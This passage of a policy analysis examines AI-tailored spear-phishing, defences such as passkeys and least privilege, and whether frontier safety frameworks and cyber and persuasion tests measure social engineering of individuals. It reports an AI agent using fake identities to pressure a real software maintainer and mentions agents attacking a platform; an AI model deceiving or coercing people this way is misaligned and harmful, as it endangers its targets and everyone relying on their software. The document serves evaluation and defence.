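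*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger improvement. Over 12 months of continuous training, the share of employees who fell for a simulated attack dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But this compares different months, and by its own account the study could not fully remove other influences. At UC San Diego Health, the click rate could vary by a factor of 17 depending on the lure, so using lures that were somewhat easier to spot late in the year could have produced the same drop.

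Ho and colleagues point to the same problem in earlier field studies that measured progress over time without an untrained control group. Laboratory studies also tend to find larger benefits, but their volunteers may spend 15 minutes on material that employees close within seconds. The randomized workplace studies are the better guide, and they suggest that the effects of common forms of training range from slightly harmful to slightly helpful.

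None of these studies tested training against lures a model had tailored to each person. If training also reduced the odds of a click on such lures by 9.5%, an employer with 1,000 staff and Braunschweig's click rate would get about 95 clicks instead of 104.

A warning attached to a suspicious email might help more than training months earlier. Liu and colleagues showed ten emails to 20 people with computer science backgrounds, half of whom also saw PiMRef's explanations. That half classified significantly more emails correctly and took about 13.5 seconds less per email. The study was small and covered a narrow range of emails, since all five phishing emails were academic invitations and all five genuine ones were security notices.

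### After the click

Some recipients will click despite filters and training, so the harm depends largely on what a click can lead to. The measures below don't require anyone to recognize the email as fake.

*Phishing-resistant login.* If the archive's login requires a second factor, a password that Nadia types into a fake page is not enough to get in. Codes from a text message or an app give weaker protection because the fake page can ask for the code too. A security key or passkey avoids this problem because it uses a secret key, stored on her device, that works only for the web address where she registered it. If Indiana University had required this kind of login in 2005, the 349 students who entered a valid password on the fake page would not have given an attacker access to their accounts.

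Least privilege means that each account gets access only to what its owner's job requires. If an attacker takes over Nadia's account, they can read her files but not the town's payroll. Czybik and colleagues also recommend dividing the network into separate parts, opening risky attachments in an isolated environment, and monitoring systems so that staff can quickly cut off an affected computer.

*Confirmation through a second channel.* Login protection doesn't help if someone persuades an employee to send money. A rule that staff must confirm every change of bank details by phone, using a number they already have and not one from the email, covers this case. When Heiding and colleagues asked language models how to respond to suspicious emails, the models also recommended checking the request through another channel. Putting the caller off had a similar effect in the phone trial by Figueiredo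 and colleagues.

Czybik and colleagues consider technical controls the most reliable and scalable protection against phishing, but their trial, which measured only clicks, did not test this.

### Publishing less personal information

If reconnaissance depends on public pages, removing some of them should make it harder. Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting unnecessary personal details, but add that universities and public bodies can't remove the names, roles and addresses people need to contact them.

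Their own results complicate this advice, because staff with rich profiles clicked on tailored emails about half as often as those with thin ones. The reason for the difference is unclear, so it doesn't show that Nadia would be safer if she published more. But thin profiles were enough for effective lures, so shortening a long profile may achieve little. An attacker who finds nothing has to fall back on a weaker, generic email, but few employees can disappear from the web completely.

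Removing particular details makes more sense than reducing the total amount of public information. Heiding and colleagues suggest sorting the information by whether it is useful to the person, to an attacker, to both or to neither, and first removing what helps only the attacker. The notice of Nadia's talk has to stay up because it brings in an audience. An old project page that names her coworkers could probably go, and the survey by Francia and colleagues suggests that such details are the ones that help an attacker.

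An employer can also make the remaining information harder to connect. The Braunschweig system searched only for email addresses, so replacing the addresses on web pages with contact forms would have hidden some pages from it. This would do little against an agent that starts with a name and an employer, as the one in the volunteer trial did. No trial has removed information about a random half of a workforce and then compared click rates, so we can only guess how much any of these steps helps.

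## Whether safety tests of new models cover social engineering of individuals

Filters, training and security keys help once a model that can write tailored lures exists, but developers can act earlier by testing models before release. Most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began publishing these policies in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

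The frameworks work in similar ways. A developer picks a domain, such as cyberattacks, and works out how a model could contribute to severe harm in it. It uses this to set a threshold, which is the set of capabilities a model would need to make that harm noticeably more likely. If tests show that a new model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, such as monitoring or tighter security, usually before release.

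OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two kinds of test. Every covered model goes through automated tests that are easy to repeat. When the results need confirmation, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model. The automated tests use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it.

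Developers do all of this only within the domains they have chosen. Suppose a criminal has an AI agent research 1,000 people, including Nadia Brandt, and send each a tailored email with a link to a fake login page. Whether anyone tests a new model's ability to do this depends on which domain the campaign falls under.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion under its framework. In the beta version, it tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In the version of April 15, 2025, it tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says that the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and that persuasion does not meet this definition.

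OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to harm, tests must be able to measure it, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

Automated spear-phishing meets some of these criteria. Field trials can measure it, and researched emails were not available for a few cents each in 2021. Banks can reverse some fraudulent transfers, but victims cannot undo the theft of documents. Spear-phishing does not meet the severity criterion, at least if one counts only victims' financial losses. Americans reported losing $17.7 billion to all cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, less than a tenth of $200 billion, the low end of "hundreds of billions".

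Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal, while others commended OpenAI for publishing an updated framework voluntarily. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, rejects the decision to drop persuasion and argues that developers should also defend against attacks they cannot describe in detail. That argument is stronger for autonomous models than for phishing, where the attack is well understood and people disagree about how much harm it does.

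OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists three other places where the company will deal with persuasion: the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The restrictions on campaigning do not apply to a fake map society.

OpenAI's Model Spec might cover social engineering of individuals. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 and reorganized it around five values, including minimizing harm, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, notes that the description of the spec's highest-ranking rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. But Nadia's job, employer and talk are all public, so an agent could compile her profile without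 exposing anything private.

OpenAI announced a revision of the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, after its own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence had suggested that its Astra model might reach the highest cyber threshold. The plans concern monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment. The announcement does not mention fraud or persuasion.

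### Where a phishing campaign falls today

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI gives two ways to reach the threshold: automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. A model that only wrote excellent lures would do neither, although the definition, taken literally, describes automated spear-phishing quite well, since the hours of research per target were the bottleneck.

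OpenAI mentions social engineering in the framework under Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. This is a research category, so OpenAI studies it and works on ways to measure it but has set no threshold. It also differs from the example, in which the criminal tells the agent what to do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Its definition of severe harm includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*. The document has three tiers for cyber offense, and a phishing campaign fits the lowest, which covers material help with active operations that use known methods. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election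 interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, keeps the threshold and still labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with them, reasonably resulting in additional harm at a severe scale.

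Google's definition fits a chatbot that wins someone's trust over a week better than it fits an email. Nadia reads one message, supposedly from a map society, and either clicks or doesn't. She doesn't interact with the model that wrote the question about her talk. If she replies and the agent answers, the campaign comes closer to the definition.

Google's cyber domain includes help with preparing an attack, which could cover reconnaissance, but its threshold also requires additional harm at a severe scale. Version 3.1 added a second type of threshold for significant but not severe harm. So far Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and one for models that might undermine human control. It says it may add others, and large-scale fraud would be an obvious candidate.

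In February 2025, Meta's framework still explicitly listed automated scams and fraud among its threats, as TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky to release* reported, and treated them as a cyber outcome. In April 2026, Meta announced a revised version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The revision focuses on catastrophic risks in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Under it, a phishing campaign would count if the model contributed substantially to one of the catastrophic outcomes Meta defines for cybersecurity.

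Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, set formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It treated cyber operations as an area to investigate. xAI's 2025 framework covered malicious use, including cyberattacks, and loss of control. Neither 2025 document had a threshold for fraud or for deceiving individuals.

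The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks that every signatory has to assess. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy based on a draft of the code, lists them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code's definition of manipulation is broader than OpenAI's examples because it mentions deception and personalized targeting, but it concerns manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Manipulating one archivist in Ellerby would not fit that definition, though manipulating 100,000 people like her might.

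The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, sets no thresholds. It discusses scams under the criminal use of AI-generated content, separately from cyberattacks and from influence and manipulation. The risk taxonomy used by the AI Incident Database also has a separate heading for "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". So people who catalogue harms tend to give social engineering of individuals its own category, while people who set thresholds for models tend to divide it between two other categories.

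| Document | Closest category for the campaign | What the category is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Cybersecurity | Whole operations against hardened targets, software vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyber offense, lowest tier | Help with known methods of attack |
| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | Cyber or harmful manipulation | Additional harm at a severe scale |
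| Meta, version 2 (2026) | Cybersecurity | Catastrophic outcomes |
| Anthropic, 2025 version | Cyber operations, under investigation | No formal threshold |
| xAI, 2025 version | Malicious use | Weapons and major cyberattacks |
| EU code of practice | Cyber offence or harmful manipulation | Large-scale attacks, large populations, high-stakes decisions |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Criminal use of AI-generated content | A survey of evidence, no thresholds |

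### What cyber tests measure

Developers typically begin with the worst outcomes and work backwards to the tests, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its examples of such outcomes are destructive attacks on critical infrastructure and major economic damage from data breaches. It suggests studying historical cases such as NotPetya, the malware that disrupted companies worldwide in 2017.

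Tests built this way mostly target software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses a simulated corporate network in which an agent must complete 32 steps to finish its attack. The test measures how far an agent can get through the network's technical defenses. No employee reads an email at any step, so being good at deceiving staff doesn't help a model.

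OpenAI describes its highest cyber threshold in similar terms. According to its *Path to Astra*, Astra reaches the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. This finding gives employers a strong reason to install updates quickly, but it doesn't measure how many of their staff would click on Astra's emails.

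*CyberSecEval 3* (2024), an earlier cyber test from Meta, did include phishing. One model played an attacker who knew personal details about a target, a second played the target, and a third judged how persuasive the attacker was. Meta concluded that Llama 3 405B, its largest model at the time, could carry out moderately persuasive spear-phishing conversations, about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. Like a real attack, the test combined a profile, a deceptive message and a harmful goal, but the targets were invented, so the attacker did not have to research them.

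### What persuasion tests measure

Google tests manipulation on people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a representative who described a new set of evaluations with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) shows how such an experiment runs:

1. Researchers recruit participants and record what they think about a topic.
2. They assign each participant at random to one of three groups. One group gets no AI, while in the other two the participants deal with a model that is steering them, either under explicit instructions to do so or without them.
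3. They ask for the participants' opinions again and give them an opportunity to act.
4. The participants answer a survey, and the researchers explain the experiment to them.

The comparison with the group without AI shows how much of the change is due to the model. Google DeepMind also separates efficacy (how well the manipulation works) from propensity (how readily the model attempts it). Both matter for phishing, since a model that rarely deceives people unprompted could still be very good at it when an attacker asks.

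Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that the models they tested were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. For studying fraud, donations are a better measure than changed opinions because they cost participants money, and they are a stricter measure than clicks.

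But persuading someone to give to a cause is different from deceiving them, because a donor knows what the money is for and can weigh the arguments. A phishing email hides what is being asked, so the recipient has no reason to weigh anything. Nadia could enter her password on a page that looks like the archive's login without changing any of her opinions. A model could be very good at arguing for a cause and still invent a map society that she could look up and find does not exist.

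While persuasion was still a tracked category, OpenAI ran a test closer to a scam, called MakeMePay, in which one model tried to talk another into handing over money. The test is described in the system card for OpenAI's o1 model (2024). *CyberSecEval 3* also used a simulated victim, but it gave the attacker personal details to work with, which MakeMePay did not.

| Test | Target | What counts as success | What is missing for spear-phishing |
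|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step range | Simulated network | Steps completed | Any person to deceive |
| Google DeepMind's experiments | Volunteers | Changed attitude or behavior | Research on a named person, an invented sender |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People | Changed opinions, donations | Harm to the person persuaded |
| MakeMePay | Another model | Payment | Research, real people |
| *CyberSecEval 3* | Another model with an invented profile | Judged persuasiveness | Research, real people |

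None of these tests has an agent research a real person, deceive that person and try to get them to do something harmful. The trials by Heiding and colleagues and by Czybik and colleagues come closest, with systems that researched real people and sent them deceptive emails. Academic researchers ran both trials after the models were already public, and the only harmful act they tried to elicit was a click.

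### An agent and a software maintainer

The strongest sign that a single agent can combine these skills is a case AISI reported in August 2026. An agent used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into shared software.

In the phishing trials, an attacker who failed with one recipient could move on to the next. The agent in this case had to deal with a particular person, because a maintainer may be the only person who can approve a change. If the maintainer gives in, the harm can reach everyone who installs the software. People have used the same approach. Before a hidden backdoor in the XZ Utils compression software came to light in 2024, several accounts had pressed its maintainer to share control of the project.

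A test that recorded only whether an agent got its code into the software would have counted the pressure as one step among many, or not recorded it at all. A persuasion experiment would not have covered it either, because participants know they are in a study and the researchers choose the topic.

The case shows that an agent with access to the outside world can involve people even when the test doesn't include them. One case can't show how often agents would do this or how often it would work.

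### Is the harm too small to count?

Those who see no gap can argue that frontier safety frameworks exist for catastrophes, and a stolen password is not one. The FBI figures can be used to check this argument. At an average loss of about $1,120 per phishing complaint, it would take about 890,000 victims to reach the $1 billion in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. At the click rate from Braunschweig and the middle conversion rate in Heiding and colleagues' profit model, about one recipient in 410 becomes a victim, so the campaign would need some 365 million recipients, more than the population of the United States.

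Business email compromise would reach $1 billion with far fewer victims. At an average loss of $120,000 per complaint, about 8,300 would be enough. Americans already report losing over $3 billion a year to this kind of fraud, but those losses are spread over many separate incidents, and the $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. Whether thousands of thefts by one group using one tool would count as a single incident is a legal question.

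So the argument holds for people like Nadia, who would lose some money or an account. It is weaker when attackers use the victim to reach something else. The damage then depends on what the victim's account can access or, if the victim maintains software, on how many people use it, and averages from fraud complaints don't account for either factor.

The argument also depends on where developers set their thresholds. Google already uses a lower threshold in some domains, so one for harm that is widespread but not catastrophic would not be new. The EU code's reference to large populations also supports this.

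### Do usage policies and monitoring cover it?

Another reply is that phishing is already against the rules and developers look for people who break them. OpenAI makes this argument about harmful manipulation in general. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) shows that companies investigate such misuse. Its August edition has a chapter on cyber misuse of Meta's AI models and another on fraud, with case studies of scam networks that Meta has disrupted.

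Monitoring has an advantage over pre-release testing because it deals with what attackers actually do, rather than an estimate of what they might do.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't monitor or withdraw the model afterwards. Testing before release is therefore its last chance to find a risk while it can still withhold the model. Meta's framework covers both open and closed releases, so it would be a good place for such a test.

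Monitoring also can't show the public whether a new model is much better at social engineering than the last one. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (April 2026) concluded that safeguards had reduced the new model's catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in the Meta AI app. An employer deciding how to protect its staff would need a different measure, such as the share of people who fall for the model's lures compared with its predecessor's.

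### Does phishing already count as a step in cyberattacks?

The third reply is that phishing doesn't need a separate category, because it is a common way into a network and the cyber category covers the whole attack. OpenAI's mention of social engineering under Long-range Autonomy and Google's inclusion of preparation in its cyber domain support this reading.

The importance of the missing step depends on how many people an attacker can target. In Braunschweig, staff with public information clicked on 10.4% of the automated personalized emails and 5.9% of the generic ones. If each person decides independently, the chance of at least one click among n recipients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the click rate.

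| Recipients | Generic email | Personalized email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 26% | 42% |
| 50 | 95% | 99.6% |

An attacker who can email 50 employees will almost certainly get a click even with an ordinary lure, so a better one adds little. A click does not guarantee a break-in, and 50 similar emails are more likely to alert the security team. Still, the calculation suggests that leaving staff out of a simulated network does not distort the results much when the target is a large organization. The 32-step range tests the technical steps after the click, which are harder.

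The quality of the lure makes a considerable difference when the target is a small team or a single person. Personalization raises the chance that at least one of five people clicks by 16 percentage points, and nearly doubles the chance for one person. The maintainer in AISI's report belongs in the top row of the table, as do Nadia and most other private individuals, who are the attacker's whole target rather than a way into something larger.

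The reply therefore holds for attacks on big organizations, which the cyber category was designed for, but not for attacks on particular people. In those cases, the cyber tests leave out the step that decides whether the attack succeeds, and the persuasion tests leave out the research on the target and the deception.

The case for a gap in testing is stronger than the case for a gap in the frameworks. Several framework categories could include tailored phishing if a developer read them broadly, but the tests described above would not show whether a new model had become much better at it. Measuring this could be useful even if the harm is too small to meet a catastrophic threshold, because employers, banks and regulators could act on the results.

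### What a suitable test would measure

A useful test would begin with what an attacker has, such as a name and an employer, and follow the attack to a harmless version of its end. It would have to report more than a click rate:

- how many facts the agent found about each person, and how many of them that person confirmed
- how many recipients opened the link, entered login details on a test page that doesn't store them, or reported the message
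- the cost per person in computing and in human time
- the same figures for a generic message, a skilled human writer, the developer's previous model and a small open model

Click rates depend heavily on who receives the emails, so the comparisons matter more than the totals. Comparing the new model with the developer's previous one shows the effect of the release, and comparing it with the small open model shows how much it adds to what attackers could do anyway. Google measures its misuse thresholds against a baseline without generative AI, so testing against them also requires the human writer and the generic message.

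Dividing the evaluation into automated tests and deep dives, as OpenAI does, would keep the cost down. A developer could recruit a panel of volunteers, have them check the facts an agent finds about them, and use the results to score the research of every new model. The volunteers would have to consent, but the test involves no deception and nobody receives a lure. The developer would need to replace the panel from time to time, because the answers could otherwise end up in the models' training data.

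A developer would then run a trial with real emails only if a new model were much better at researching targets. Such a trial would need about 680 people for each model to detect an increase in the click rate from 10% to 15%. A developer could run one once or twice a year, but not for every release.

The test should cover the safeguards as well as the model. If a version that rarely refuses writes good lures and the public version doesn't, refusals offer some protection. To check the claim that monitoring catches what refusals miss, testers could run a campaign against consenting participants from an ordinary account, without telling the monitoring team, and record how many profiles the agent completed before anyone noticed. A developer that relies on monitoring instead of testing has particular reason to publish that number.

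### Ethical limits

More realistic tests are harder to justify. Warning recipients that a phishing email is coming makes them more careful, but without a warning they have not agreed to receive it. The volunteers in the 101-person trial had agreed only to marketing emails, and staff in Braunschweig could not opt out. A review board can approve some deception if the researchers explain it afterwards, but it would reasonably be stricter with a developer testing a commercial product than with a university studying awareness training.

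Even when a person agrees to take part in a test, the agent may collect facts about their coworkers and family, who have not agreed. Researchers could limit the agent to work-related pages and delete what it finds about anyone else, but that would make it weaker than a real attacker's agent. Excluding health, money and relationships as subjects for a lure would also weaken it.

The people at greatest risk are the hardest to include in tests. Researchers have good reason to screen out volunteers in severe distress, as Gressel and colleagues did in their chat study, so a test on healthy volunteers would tend to understate the danger to severely distressed people. Researchers could not ethically fix this by changing the sample. Interviews with past victims might show which tactics worked on them without exposing anyone to a new attempt.

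An agent in such a test also needs technical limits on whom it can contact. It should be able to read the web but not post, register accounts or send messages. A person should release each email, and only to an address on the participant list. Without these limits, an agent told to succeed might write to a colleague of the target or create a false identity, as the one in AISI's report did.

Developers should publish success rates, costs and comparisons, but not the lures or the instructions that produced them. Some details of the method would also have to stay private, which would make the results harder to check independently. An outside body such as AISI could repeat part of the test with full access to confirm the results, if it followed the same consent rules.
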